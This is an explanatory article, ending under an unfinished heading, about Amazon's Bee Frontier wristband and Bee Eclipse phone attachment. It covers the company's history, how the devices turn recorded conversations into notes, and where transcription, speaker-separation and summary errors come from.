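# Amazon's Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse: AI devices that turn conversations into notes

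## What did Amazon launch, and where did Bee come from?

On 15 October 2026, Amazon launched the Bee Frontier and the Bee Eclipse, two small devices that pick up the conversations around their owner and, with a phone app and AI software, turn them into written summaries, to-do lists and reminders. The Frontier goes on the wrist or clips to clothing, and the Eclipse attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. Amazon agreed to buy Bee, then a San Francisco startup, in July 2025. The company had a handful of employees and one device at the time, a $49.99 wristband called the Bee Pioneer.

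### The launch of 15 October 2026

Amazon (2026) describes Bee as a "personal AI" that notes details such as dates and times so that its owner can stay attentive to the other person. The announcement opens with two friends who make a plan and immediately forget when it is. Its examples are modest: coffee plans made in passing, dish soap somebody promised to buy, and arrival times for a holiday a family is planning over the phone.

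Only the Frontier went on sale that day, at $74.99 on Amazon's site, 50% more than the Pioneer had cost. Amazon announced the Eclipse at $99.99 in four colours but said only that it would be "available soon", as Rao (2026) reported in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*. Ordinary customers had therefore not yet used the Eclipse when Amazon described it at launch. Four days later Amazon still had not named a release date, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Sells Bee Frontier for $74.99, Plans Phone-Mounted Eclipse* (2026).

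Along with the hardware, Amazon announced a desktop app to join the phone app. Bee can also connect to Alexa+, Amazon's voice assistant built on large language models, so an owner can ask a speaker what came out of a meeting. *Amazon's new AI devices can listen to conversations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Bee will connect to Amazon.com and turn products people mention in conversation into shopping suggestions, for users who opt in. All three features require a subscription, Bee Pro. Without it, a buyer who pays $74.99 gets only the device and the basic notes.

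### How a conversation becomes a note

Bee's devices, like other AI note-takers, are the front end of a chain of software, and most of what can go right or wrong happens further down that chain. Suppose two colleagues are at lunch, one of them wearing a Bee, and the other offers to send over the budget by Thursday.

The microphone picks up speech along with background noise, such as cutlery and conversation at the next table. The Pioneer already had two microphones and noise filtering to deal with this, and a button for starting and stopping audio capture. The device sends the audio to an app on the owner's paired phone. The heavy processing happens on remote servers. In July 2025, Bee was sending its data to the cloud and hoped to build a more powerful device that could do this processing itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon buys wearable AI device maker Bee for an undisclosed sum*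 (2025).

The next step is speech-to-text, which uses a neural network trained on many hours of speech, usually paired with transcripts. The model takes in short slices of sound and outputs the most likely sequence of words. When a lorry goes past or the speaker mumbles, it can still produce a fluent guess that looks just like the words around it in the transcript. Bee's sales page for the Pioneer lists 40 languages.

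A transcript alone does not show who promised the budget. For that, the software needs speaker separation, or diarization, which works out who said which words. The usual method cuts the audio into short stretches, reduces each to a list of numbers that characterises the voice, and groups the stretches with similar numbers. Some systems do this before transcription and others alongside it. The resulting labels are "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", without names. To name a voice, the software needs a reference sample. Bee asks the owner for one during setup so that it can recognise them, but the colleague across the table has not provided one.

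A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, then writes notes from the labelled transcript. Its instructions might be to write a three-line summary, or to list every commitment with its deadline and the name of the person who made it. If all has gone well, the owner gets a note that the colleague will send the budget by Thursday, and perhaps a reminder to look out for it.

The last step is storage. Amazon states that it deletes the audio once the software has processed it. The transcripts, summaries and to-dos remain, along with the "memories" that the software distils from them. When the owner asks a month later what the colleague had promised, Bee answers from this stored data, which makes it more than a transcription service.

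Later steps don't reliably catch mistakes made in earlier ones. If the speech-to-text model turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the language model will write a summary with "fifty" in it. If speaker separation swaps the two voices, the owner gets a to-do that belongs to the colleague. Deleting the audio protects everyone who was at the lunch, but it also removes the only record anyone could use to check the notes.

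### Bee before Amazon, 2022 to July 2025

Maria de Lourdes Zollo and Ethan Sutin founded Bee in 2022, according to Preqin's *Bee AI*, an entry in a database for investors. Zollo was chief executive and Sutin chief technology officer. The company's legal name was Bluush Inc., and it did business as Bee. In *Our mission is to build personal AI that puts people first*, Bee described itself as a small team whose members had worked at Twitter, TikTok, Uber, Tencent, Telegram and several other technology firms.

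In July 2024 Bee raised $7 million in seed funding, usually a startup's first substantial round from outside investors. Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family, led the round. The other investors were the venture firms Greycroft, New Wave and Banana Capital, and the media entrepreneur Brian Bedol. According to FinSMEs' *Bee Raises $7M in Seed Funding*, Bee planned to launch that autumn. It missed that date by at least a few months.

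Around the time of that round, Zollo stressed that the company's core was software, Li reported for the technology site BTW Media. She said Bee had added a device mainly to make the experience smoother and to rely less on the phone's own microphone. Her larger plan was what she called a "cloud mirror" of the user's smartphone. According to SiliconANGLE, Bee would have access to a person's email and social media accounts so that it could give timely reminders and send messages on that person's behalf. Under this plan, the wristband would give the assistant the person's conversations in addition to their written messages.

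The public first saw the Bee Pioneer in January 2025 at CES, the annual consumer electronics trade fair in Las Vegas. It looked like a fitness band without a screen. Bee sold it for $49.99 and shipped only within the United States. It cost less than earlier AI gadgets, and SiliconANGLE credited the price for Bee's doing better than Humane, whose much more expensive AI Pin had already failed. The press also mentioned a $19 monthly subscription, although Bee's own sales page described a paid tier as a future offering. The software also ran on the Apple Watch, which fits Zollo's view of the hardware as secondary. Android users had only an early version with a few core features, which Bee was not actively supporting.

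It is hard to establish how many people owned a Pioneer when Amazon moved to buy Bee. Total Retail's *Amazon Buying AI Wearables Startup Bee* noted that in July 2025 Bee's website listed the wristband as on back order "due to incredibly high demand". Tom's Guide's *Amazon buys wearable AI startup Bee* described it as still in preorder, with a launch due in September, while SiliconANGLE wrote that Bee had launched earlier in the year. These accounts are consistent if Bee had shipped some early units and was taking orders for the next batch. Bee claimed that "thousands" relied on the product every day. The back order shows that demand exceeded supply, but a company this small may not have had many units to sell.

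### The acquisition

Zollo announced the sale in a LinkedIn post on 22 July 2025. She wrote that Bee began by imagining "a world where AI is truly personal", and that joining Amazon would let it bring "agentic" AI (AI that carries out tasks as well as answers questions) to more customers. Amazon confirmed the deal but did not disclose the price.

Bee was a small company. LinkedIn listed between two and ten employees, according to Shibu (2025), in *Amazon Is Acquiring Bee, an AI Wearable Startup*, and an Amazon spokesperson said that Bee's staff had received offers to join Amazon. Given the headcount, the $7 million in funding and a wristband on back order, Amazon seems to have been paying for a team and working software more than for an established business, though outsiders can't be sure without knowing the price.

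The deal's closing date is less clear than its announcement date. In July 2025, an Amazon spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the two sides had signed but not closed, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Moves Into AI Wearables With Bee Deal*, and Amazon told Tom's Guide that they were still separate companies. The best later evidence is a post from early January 2026, in which Zollo wrote that Bee had shipped four major features in 90 days since joining Amazon, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. If those 90 days fell between the closing and her post, the deal closed between late July and early October 2025.

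The sale left open whether Amazon would keep Bee's policy of storing no audio and training no AI models on what customers said. In July 2025, Amazon's spokesperson said that the company "cares deeply" about privacy, had never been in the business of selling personal information, and would work with Bee to give users more control. SiliconANGLE pointed out that none of this committed Amazon to keeping the rule on audio. Amazon did keep the rule as a stated policy. Zollo repeated it in January 2026, and it was among the main claims of the October launch.

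### Why Amazon wanted a listening wristband

Amazon said little in July 2025 about why it wanted Bee. Alexa's position at the time and executives' comments over the following months suggest the most likely reasons.

GeekWire put the number of Alexa-enabled devices at more than 600 million, but most people know Alexa as a speaker that sits on a shelf and responds to its name. Amazon began rolling out Alexa+, the rebuilt version, in March 2025 and counted tens of millions of customers for it by January 2026. Alexa+ was still best at household tasks. Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa and the Echo speakers, claimed that 76% of what customers did with it was impossible with any other AI, and his examples were controlling devices around the house and managing a family's logistics. In a December interview with Fortune (2025), Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices division, said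 he wanted "ambient" AI around the house, meaning AI that works in the background without anyone having to open an app. His examples included grocery orders and whether anybody had fed the dogs.

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were already on people's phones. When the deal became public, TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before* noted that Alexa, by contrast, had mostly been stuck inside the house, despite smart glasses and other attempts, and that Bee offered Amazon a way into the conversations people have elsewhere. Rausch more or less confirmed this in January 2026, when he told GeekWire that taking Alexa+ further beyond the home would be a big push that year and hinted at new "personal mobile devices" from Amazon.

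Bee also worked differently from Alexa, which may have mattered as much as its being worn on the wrist. Alexa answers requests, so it learns little about its user beyond which timers, songs and weather reports they ask for. Bee's founders believed that AI also has to learn from a person's relationships and daily life. A device that is on through meetings and lunches gathers the context an assistant would need to offer help before anyone asks. It also picks up a lot of other people's talk, which is the source of most objections to Bee.

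Before buying Bee, Amazon sold Halo, a line of health-tracking wristbands comparable to Fitbit's. Halo made little impact in a crowded market for step counting and sleep tracking, and Amazon shut it down in 2023 to cut costs. Bee has a different purpose, and even the new Frontier does no health tracking. In *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable*, Oreskovic (2025) placed Bee among the gadget startups Amazon had bought, including the doorbell maker Ring and Eero, which makes home wifi equipment. Oreskovic also thought the wristband raised interesting possibilities while Panay was rebuilding Alexa.

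Amazon's competitors were also investing in hardware. Meta was putting money into smart glasses, and OpenAI had bought the hardware startup of Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. Amazon arguably needed some position in AI wearables, and buying a company of ten people or fewer was probably a cheap way to get one.

TechRadar was suspicious from the start. It recalled the common joke that people mention a product aloud and then see it in their Amazon recommendations, and suggested that Bee might make this part of the business model. Fifteen months later, Amazon launched a very similar feature, though only for subscribers who switch it on. This does not prove that shopping was the motive in July 2025. Neither Zollo nor Rausch gave it as one, and both talked about reaching people beyond the home. But Amazon is a retailer, so the idea probably came up.

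### The first months inside Amazon

Zollo gave the first public account of Bee under Amazon's ownership in a post on the company's news site, timed to CES in January 2026. She wrote that the founders had never imagined ending up at Amazon but had come to think their plan needed a partner with scale and expertise. She called Bee and Alexa "natural complements" and described the aim as AI that understands and helps its user "at home, on the go, across every surface throughout your day". In its overview of the fair, Amazon (2026) presented Bee as the newest part of its devices division, alongside Fire TV, Ring and Alexa+.

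Bee had gained three features since the takeover. Voice Notes lets the owner press the button and dictate a thought. It is the simplest of the three and raises the fewest questions, because it is meant to capture only the owner's voice. Actions connects Bee to email and a calendar. When the owner mentions in conversation that they need to send an email or arrange a meeting, Bee can draft the email or create the invitation. This brings Bee closer to the "cloud mirror" of 2024, because the assistant can now act on the owner's accounts as well as take information from them.

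Daily Insights is the most ambitious and the hardest to assess. It looks for patterns across weeks of conversations, including trends in the owner's mood and shifts in their relationships, and recommends personal goals. Zollo wrote that this is where customers found Bee most personal, like a coach who knows their life. She gave no figures for that and no test of whether the patterns are real, which matters because a language model asked to find a theme in a few weeks of transcripts will generally find one.

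Zollo listed a fourth feature, Templates, which adapts a summary to its setting. A student gets a study plan from a lecture, for example, and a salesperson gets next steps from a client meeting. She described Templates in the future tense, which seems inconsistent with the count of four features already shipped. Templates was in the product by the October 2026 launch.

Zollo's post also said that many customers had bought Bee for meetings and lectures but then kept it on outside work. They began asking it questions such as how they were really spending their time, or which commitments they had lost track of. To answer, Bee drew on months of conversations, along with emails, calendar entries and health data from Apple's HealthKit. This is the seller's account, and Zollo did not say how many customers used Bee this way. It does fit Bee's later direction, since Amazon's October 2026 launch announcement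 gave personal matters such as dish soap and holiday plans as much space as office work.

Zollo had called Bee and Alexa complementary, but in January she did not say how they would work together in practice. Rausch was talking about taking Alexa+ outside the home, but Amazon declined to give GeekWire any details of plans to integrate the two. Bee remained a separate product with its own app for nine more months. The launch on 15 October 2026 then added a connection that lets Alexa+ read out Bee's summaries and to-dos once the owner has linked the accounts. The two are still separate products, and Bee still turns the speech into notes.

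## What do the two devices do?

The Bee Frontier and the Bee Eclipse both turn conversations into notes, using the same app. The Frontier's microphones are on the owner's body, while the Eclipse's are on the phone. This difference in placement leads to most of the practical differences between them, including which conversations each is likely to pick up clearly.

### The hardware

Most of the figures below come from Amazon and Bee. Two of the figures for the Eclipse, its four microphones and 4.6 mm thickness, come from *Amazon Bee* (Fernandez, 2026), an article on a Paris web agency's site. These two are less certain than the rest because Amazon's launch announcement doesn't include them.

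| | Bee Frontier | Bee Eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Silicone wristband, or a clip for clothing | Flat attachment for the back of a phone, held on by magnets |
| Microphones | Two | Four, according to Fernandez |
| Battery life claimed | Up to 7 days | More than 21 days |
| Water resistance | IP67 | No rating in the launch announcement |
| Charging | USB-C | USB-C |
| Size | No dimensions in the launch announcement | About the size of a credit card; 4.6 mm thick, according to Fernandez |
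| Colours | Lavender, Sage, Onyx | Silver, Midnight, Honey, Blush |
| US price | $74.99 | $99.99 |
| Availability, December 2026 | On sale in the United States since 15 October | Announced, with no sale date reported |
| Phones | iPhones; phones with Android 13 or newer in the United States | The same, if they have MagSafe or Qi2 magnets |
| Languages it transcribes | More than 40 | More than 40 |

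A credit card is about 0.76 mm thick, so a 4.6 mm Eclipse would be about as thick as six stacked cards. Amazon's comparison with a credit card therefore applies to the device's outline, not its thickness.

The Frontier's hardware is similar to the Pioneer's, including the clip, USB-C port and seven-day battery. The clearest hardware improvement is its IP67 rating, which means it keeps out dust and survives half an hour under up to a metre of fresh water. Bee told Pioneer owners not to swim or shower with theirs. Tech Stories Online's *Bee Frontier AI Wearable and Bee Eclipse Phone Attachment Listed on Amazon* (2026) gives the IP67 rating only for the Frontier, so Eclipse owners should probably keep theirs dry until Amazon gives a rating.

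Fernandez puts the Frontier's week of battery life at 160 hours, or nearly seven full days, the same figure Bee gave for the Pioneer. It is unclear from this figure how many of those hours the microphones are on, and capturing speech and sending it to a phone generally drains a battery much faster than standby. The same doubt applies to the Eclipse's three weeks, which Fernandez lists among the claims that still need an outside test.

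Android owners are better off than they were with the Pioneer because Bee now offers them an app with the same core features as the iPhone version. The Eclipse also needs a phone with the right magnets. Romero (2026), in *Amazon launches two Bee AI recorders to remember everything you say*, lists MagSafe, Apple's ring of magnets, and Qi2, a wireless charging standard that uses a similar ring. Many Android phones have neither, though a magnetic case may solve that.

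The language count refers to speech that Bee can transcribe. Before the launch, the App Store entry for Bee listed English as the app's only interface language, iOS 17.6 as the minimum version, and 18+ as the age rating.

### One button, one light and a timer

Each device has one button that turns the microphones on and off, and a light that stays lit while they are on. To get notes on a conversation, the owner presses the button at the start and again at the end.

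The Pioneer's button had other functions too, according to Bee's guide to the device. Holding it down let the owner ask Bee a question, and the phone beeped to confirm that voice mode was active. A double press made Bee process the current conversation immediately instead of waiting for it to end, though owners could assign that gesture to something else in the settings. Five quick presses put the device into pairing mode, and the light flashed blue-green. The light was green during capture and off otherwise. Amazon's announcement describes only the on-off function for the new devices, so the other gestures may have changed.

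The third control is a timer that can switch Bee off after a period without sound if the owner forgets the second press. Amazon mentions 5 and 15 minutes as examples. Fernandez gives a full range of 5 minutes to 24 hours, which matches the range Bee published for the Pioneer. The Pioneer's default was 15 minutes, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*. Amazon's announcement gives no default for the Frontier or the Eclipse.

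The timer measures silence and doesn't limit the length of a session. Every new sound presumably resets it. Suppose someone turns on a Frontier for a morning meeting, with the timer set to 15 minutes, and forgets about it. Ten minutes after the meeting ends, a colleague stops by, then somebody takes a call at the next desk, and then the owner has lunch in a busy canteen. The timer may not run out until the owner is alone in a quiet room. A television would also keep the session going.

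At the 24-hour setting, the timer rarely stops Bee, because it triggers only after a full day without any sound. Bee will usually run until the owner next presses the button or the battery dies.

### Are they "always listening"?

Much of the press thinks the Eclipse is always listening. Romero called it a version of "the always-listening device", and Shukla (2026) used the same phrase in *Amazon's New Gadgets Include An AI Assistant That's Always Listening To You*. Fernandez disagrees because the owner presses a physical button to start each capture and a light shows that it is running.

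Taken literally, the phrase is wrong. Amazon says a Frontier processes no audio until someone switches it on, even when worn. The phrase fits an Amazon Echo speaker better, since its microphones stay on all day to detect the word "Alexa", but the Echo normally sends speech to Amazon's servers only after it hears that word. Bee needs no wake word and processes everything it picks up once a session starts. It may therefore spend fewer hours listening than an Echo and still capture far more conversation.

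Bee also contributed to the label. Android Authority said the first device was meant to listen to its owner "all day, every day". On its sales page for the Pioneer, Bee promised understanding through "continuous presence" and described a short press as "Mute/unmute", which makes sense only if the microphone is normally on. A Bee help page for the same device calls the short press "Start/stop recording". The button may well have worked the same way throughout, but the second wording implies that listening begins when the owner starts it.

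Amazon still gives owners a reason to leave Bee on. It says the Frontier's battery lets the device stay with them for a full week "without interruption" and become more useful over time. The features that look for patterns across days depend on this, because an owner who records two meetings a week gives the software very little to analyze. The Eclipse seems closer to an ordinary recorder, because in Amazon's example the owner switches it on for one phone call, but its controls and app allow sessions as long as the Frontier's.

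The devices are therefore not "always listening" by default, but the phrase is fairly accurate for an owner who presses the button in the morning and picks a long timer. "Listening until told to stop" would cover both cases. On its Pioneer page, Bee also promised a future feature that would automatically pause the device in places the owner chose, such as a doctor's surgery, and another that would keep it from processing certain topics. The button and the timer can't respond to location or topic.

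### What the app makes of a conversation

The devices have no screen, so the owner reads summaries and transcripts in the phone app or the new desktop app. An owner who doubts a line in a summary can check it against the transcript, although the transcript may contain the same mistake.

Amazon offers summary templates for lectures, care plans, brainstorms and other settings. Each setting calls for different notes, and the template helps the software choose what to keep. A student wants the lecturer's argument in order and has little use for a list of who agreed to what. Someone who arranges care for an elderly parent needs medicines, appointments and the name of the person responsible for each. In a brainstorm, the best idea may be one that nobody promised to act on, and a summary built around action items would probably drop it.

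Other features work across conversations. The owner can look back at "memories" from the past few days, or ask a chat assistant about something a friend mentioned. Bee also picks out recurring themes and recommends related goals and actions. This continues Daily Insights and raises the same doubt about whether the themes are real. The owner can easily check a suggested to-do against the conversation it came from, but a claim that work has come up too often this month is much harder to check, particularly if the owner switches Bee on mainly at work.

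Bee can also draw on other apps and services, nearly all of them through the paid plan, Bee Pro. At launch, Amazon named five:

| Link | What Bee takes from it or does with it |
|---|---|
| Gmail | Looks for important messages, suggests follow-ups and drafts emails |
| Google Calendar | Uses the owner's schedule as context and creates invitations |
| Microsoft Outlook | Gives Bee a connection to Microsoft's mail and calendar program |
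| Apple HealthKit | Adds health data to Bee's picture of the owner's wellness |
| Photos | Adds pictures to the daily memories, with context about place and occasion |

Outlook is a useful addition for office workers. The Pioneer's sales page listed only Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts, but many employers use Microsoft's software, and a meeting assistant is of limited use if it can't reach the calendar the meetings are in. Employers may not, however, let staff connect a work account to a recording device.

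The mail and calendar links work in both directions, but the health and photo links, as Amazon describes them, only send information to Bee. HealthKit stores an iPhone's health readings, such as steps, sleep and heart rate, so Android owners go without it. The Frontier has no health sensors, but Bee can comment on its owner's wellness by combining HealthKit measurements from other devices, such as an Apple Watch, with the owner's conversations. For example, it could note that someone slept badly before a difficult meeting, though it would be easy to read too much into that.

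Bee is building an interface that will let programmers connect their own software. It also promises more ready-made connections on its home page, *Your personal wearable AI*.

### A family holiday, from button press to calendar

Amazon illustrates the Eclipse with a phone call about a family holiday. The example shows some steps where the owner has to act and others where Amazon leaves it unclear whether they do.

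Nina is about to call her brother Tom to plan a few days at the coast. She has an Eclipse on her phone, has paired it with the app and gave Bee a sample of her voice during setup. She has also connected Google Calendar by signing in and granting access, which Google requires before another company's software can use her calendar. This approval covers later calls too.

Nina presses the button and the light comes on. Amazon says users are prompted to get permission from the people on a call each time they start a recording, so Nina now has to ask Tom. Amazon does not describe any step in which Tom gives Bee his answer.

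Tom tells Nina on the phone that he lands on Friday 18 December at ten past four and would like to go back to the fish restaurant they found last year. Nina offers to book a table for seven. To turn the call into notes, the Eclipse has to hear Tom as well as Nina. Bee's home page advertises "both sides of every call", but Amazon's announcement does not explain how the device picks up the other person. If the phone is on loudspeaker, the Eclipse can hear Tom's voice in the room. If Nina holds the phone to her ear, his voice comes out of a small speaker on the opposite side of the phone from the Eclipse. If she is wearing earbuds, ordinary microphones on the back of the phone, even four of them, would pick up her half of the call and almost nothing of his.

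When they have finished, Nina presses the button again. The software completes the transcript, deletes the audio and writes a summary that includes Tom's arrival time, the restaurant and the table for seven o'clock, all without needing her approval. Bee can also suggest booking the table as a to-do. Amazon doesn't describe Bee making reservations, so she still has to call the restaurant herself.

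Amazon writes that after a call Bee can "draft follow-up emails, or create calendar invites". Somebody normally has to send a draft, so an email to Tom with the plan should need Nina's approval. Amazon does not specify whether Bee would show her a calendar invitation to approve or put the event straight into her calendar, or whether an invitation can go out to Tom before she has looked at it.

That detail matters when Bee gets something wrong. If Tom had said "next Friday" instead of giving a date, Bee would have had to guess whether he meant the coming Friday or the one after. If the wrong date went only into Nina's calendar, she could correct it when she noticed. An invitation would also give Tom the wrong date, and he might trust it because it came from her. Until Amazon documents the approval step, owners would do well to check the date, time and guest list of any invitation Bee creates.

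Until the Eclipse goes on sale, the closest substitute is a Frontier on Nina's wrist and a call on loudspeaker.

### Which device suits whom

The Frontier suits people whose important conversations happen face to face and away from a desk. The owner can wear it while the phone is in a bag or charging in another room, as long as the two stay connected, and splashes in the kitchen won't harm it. Amazon says its noise filtering can cope with a crowded restaurant or an open office. The drawbacks are that the owner has to put it on, charge it about once a week and wear one more thing on the wrist, possibly beside a watch. Clipping it to a collar instead frees the wrist and brings the microphones closer to the owner's mouth.

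The Eclipse is mainly for people who want notes on phone calls or who don't like wearing gadgets. Most people already carry a phone everywhere, so they have little to remember except to charge the Eclipse every few weeks. The microphones should be well placed for a meeting when the phone lies on a table between two people. They are worse placed in a pocket, where cloth muffles speech and rubs against them. The Eclipse occupies the part of the phone where a magnetic charger, wallet or stand would go, so owners who use one of those every day may get tired of taking it off.

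Amazon announced no camera for either device, so Bee cannot see a whiteboard, a slide or a face. If a lecturer points at a diagram and says "this part here", the notes won't show which part they meant. The devices also lack a screen, so owners won't notice a mistake until they open the app. Looking at the device only confirms that the light is on. According to the Rao report, the Frontier doesn't track health either, so it won't replace a fitness band. An Apple Watch owner may not need to buy either device, since the Bee app also runs on the watch.

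## How accurate and useful are the notes?

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for any Bee device. The evidence consists of the impressions of a few reviewers, who disagree. The one reviewer known to have tried a Frontier was delighted with it. Victoria Song wore the older Pioneer for a month for the technology site The Verge. She got useful summaries of her work meetings, but also "memories" so inaccurate that she called them "fanfiction".

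### Ten days with a Frontier

Siegler (2026) reviewed a $75 Bee in *Bee Here Now*, published ten days after the launch, so he had used the device for ten days at most. He was impressed by the summaries, bullet points and suggested to-dos, which he called "Maybe not 100% accurate, but close enough" for jogging the memory. He gives no example of a mistake, so readers can't tell whether he means a misspelt name or a wrong date.

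Siegler was surprised that Bee soon worked out who his relatives were, what they were called and what they wanted, though he had given it only his own voice. Software can do this without samples of the other voices. A language model can look for clues in the transcript, such as "speaker 2" answering when someone says "thanks, Anna", and combine them over several days. The method is less reliable when people talk about somebody who isn't there, and attaching the wrong name to a voice can cause errors in many later notes. Siegler reports no such mix-up.

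He also had a dispute with a hotel that week over a bar drink he says he never ordered. Bee had been on while he talked to the bartender, and its summary agreed with his memory. This is a good use for the device, because Bee made the note before anyone had a reason to argue about it. But summaries leave things out by design, so a drink's absence from one is weaker evidence that nobody ordered it than its absence from a transcript would be.

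Siegler doesn't say how long a charge lasted or how well the Frontier worked in a loud room, so Amazon is still the only source for its claims about the battery and noise filtering. The Eclipse, which customers can't buy yet, has no published hands-on review.

### What reviewers found with the Pioneer

The other reviews are of the Pioneer, which is older hardware, and Bee has changed its software since. Several were positive. Android Authority's *I tried a new AI wearable at CES 2025* (2025) suggested that Bee "might be the real deal", though a reviewer at a trade fair has little chance to find mistakes that would show up over weeks of use. In *Skeptic's hands-on review* (2026), Quinn called Bee "distressingly, upsettingly good". That praise carries some weight from a self-described sceptic, but it comes without details of a test. TechCrunch's reviewer tried Bee in May 2026 and was "both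 intrigued and slightly creeped out", according to the headline.

The most informative trial is Song's month with the Pioneer in early 2025, which Al-Sibai retells in *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You*. The most serious failure happened on a bus, when Bee inferred that Song, a journalist in New York, had a patient in Louisiana who was going to harm someone. The app later suggested that she follow up with this patient. Bee also treated television dialogue and a Kendrick Lamar song as things people around her had said, and it confused her words with those of the people she was talking to.

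Some of these failures can happen even when the transcript is perfect. A device can produce a ridiculous to-do from a hospital drama because it treats the dialogue as part of the owner's life. Zollo told The Verge that the company was working on "liveness detection" to tell broadcasts from real conversations. In principle, software can look for the sound of a loudspeaker, which reproduces a voice differently from a human throat, or for dialogue that nobody in the room answers. But the first method could misclassify a friend on speakerphone as a broadcast, and Amazon wants people to use Bee for phone calls.

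The Pioneer's app had one safeguard. Every evening at eight, it showed the owner facts it had inferred that day and asked them to confirm or reject each one. This let Song reject the entry about the Louisiana patient, but it also gave her a daily chore. By the end of the second week she was obsessed with the summaries, and soon she was going through the "memories" that didn't match her own.

Song also found that parts of conversations she had tried to mute still seemed to appear in her daily summaries. The button press may not have registered, or somebody may have mentioned the same subject again later. An owner has to look at the light to be sure the device is muted.

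Amazon may have fixed many of these problems, since speech and language models improved enormously between early 2025 and October 2026. But Siegler's review doesn't show that it has fixed them all. He doesn't say whether he left his Frontier on in front of a television, and Song had about three times as long to find mistakes. The two reviewers also led different lives and used different devices. Only playing the same conversations to both devices could show how much has changed.

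### How errors get in

The first problem is that Bee will tend to pick up its owner's voice better than anyone else's, although the owner often wants notes on what the other person said. A Frontier on the wrist may be half a metre from the owner's mouth and a metre and a half from a friend's. In open air, a voice three times as far from the microphone arrives with about a ninth of the power, while the background noise of a restaurant stays just as loud. Filtering helps with steady noise such as an air conditioner, but much less with conversation at the next table, because that is also speech.

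Engineers measure the next stage, speech-to-text, by word error rate. They compare the machine's transcript with one that a person has carefully prepared, and count the words the machine replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). They then divide by the number of words actually spoken (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The error rate depends heavily on the recording. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the 2022 paper by Radford and colleagues on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, reports a rate of 2.7% on clear audiobook readings. On recordings of office meetings, the rate was about 17% when each speaker wore a headset and about 36% with a single distant microphone. Both meeting figures come from the same set of meetings, so they show how much microphone placement can matter. Current systems do better, so these figures are not an estimate for Bee.

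Even a low error rate leaves many mistakes in a long recording. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or 9,000 an hour, so an error rate of 5% means about 450 errors an hour. Most are harmless, such as a missing "um" or "a" in place of "the", but each counts as much toward the error rate as one that changes "I can't do Thursday" to "I can do Thursday".

Speech-to-text models can also invent speech. Koenecke and colleagues, in *Careless Whisper* (2024), ran about 13,000 short clips through Whisper in 2023 and found whole invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the transcripts. These were more common when the speaker left long pauses. Bee may use a quite different recogniser, but any device that stays on all day will pick up plenty of near-silence.

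Speaker separation is measured by the diarization error rate. This is the total time in which the software missed speech, detected speech that wasn't there or assigned speech to the wrong person, divided by the amount of speech in the recording. In its developers' tests, version 3.1 (2023) of pyannote, a widely used free program, had an error rate of about 11% on a collection of online videos and about 22% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. Short replies are difficult because a "yeah" contains very little voice to compare. Overlapping speech is harder still because the software has to identify two people in the same stretch of sound.

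The language model then writes the notes, and it can introduce errors even when the transcript is perfect. It may drop a "not" while shortening a sentence, or, probably more often, a "maybe". Someone at work might say, "I could have a look at that contract, if nobody else gets to it". A summary with a heading for action items has no good place for such a tentative offer, so it becomes "Review the contract", with a name beside it. A model instructed to list commitments may also list one that nobody made.

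A single error rate for summaries is hard to define because somebody has to decide which omissions matter. The most useful number for an owner is probably the share of suggested to-dos that are correct. If Bee suggested ten a day and 95% were correct, the owner would get a wrong one every other day on average. That might be fine for groceries, but an owner who uses the care-plan template to track a parent's medicines would need to check every line.

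### How a brother's promise becomes his sister's task

Leila wears a Frontier while she and her brother Sam talk in her kitchen about their father's medicines. Sam says, "I'll ring the pharmacy about the new dose." Leila, relieved, says "Yes, great" over his first few words.

Leila's voice is closer to the microphone, so it dominates the start of that stretch. The speaker-separation software attributes the whole stretch to her. The transcript has Leila saying, "Yes, great, I'll ring the pharmacy about the new dose." Every word is correct, so the word error rate for this exchange is zero.

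The language model correctly extracts a commitment from the line and lists it under Leila's name. That evening she finds "Ring the pharmacy about Dad's new dose" among her to-dos. She is fairly sure that Sam offered to do it, but the transcript also attributes the offer to her, and she can't check the audio because Amazon has deleted it. She can ask Sam, or she can assume she misremembered and ring the pharmacy herself, in which case she and Sam will both call.

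The reverse mistake would be worse. If Leila had made the promise and the software had assigned it to Sam, the task would be missing from her list. She would have no reason to open the transcript, and if she trusted Bee to remind her, the pharmacy might never get a call. Owners can see and delete a false to-do, but they bought Bee so they wouldn't have to remember conversations, and they can't notice a missing to-do without remembering the conversation it came from.

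### The price of deleting the audio

Amazon states that audio from Bee devices "is never stored, cannot be accessed or shared". An owner can therefore check a note only against the transcript. If the speech recogniser got the day wrong, the note and the transcript will show the same wrong day, so the note can look well supported.

Siegler writes that Bee can also make recordings, which conflicts with Amazon's statement, but he doesn't explain how. He may mean the transcript, or he may have taken the word from Bee's help page. Unless someone shows a Bee playing back a conversation, Amazon's account seems more reliable, and owners may not have a recording when they need one.

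Because Bee deletes the audio, it also can't correct old transcripts by running the recordings through better models as speech recognition improves. A sentence misheard in October stays wrong in the transcript, and Bee may still draw on it months later.

In return, not keeping the audio removes a large risk. A recording contains people's voices and tone, background sounds such as a child crying in the next room, and remarks that the transcript missed. If Amazon doesn't have the audio, a hacker can't steal it, a court can't order Amazon to hand it over, and a spouse can't play it back. This also protects the other people in the conversation, who didn't choose the device. The protection is partial because the transcript remains.

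As a compromise, Bee could keep the audio for a day, or keep only the few seconds around words that the recogniser scored as doubtful and delete them once the owner had checked them. Either would let Leila settle the question of the pharmacy, but recordings of other people would exist for a while, and Amazon could no longer promise that it stores none. A simpler improvement would be to mark doubtful words and uncertain speaker labels in the transcript, which needs no stored audio. Leila would then have seen that the speaker label was uncertain.

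For most of what Amazon advertises, deletion looks like the right choice, because a wrong note about dish soap leads at worst to buying an extra bottle. Errors in doses, prices and legal terms matter more, so the owner should get those in writing. Repeating a number aloud, as in "fifteen, one five", also helps because it gives the software two chances to get it right and the other person a chance to correct it.

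### Do the notes help people remember?

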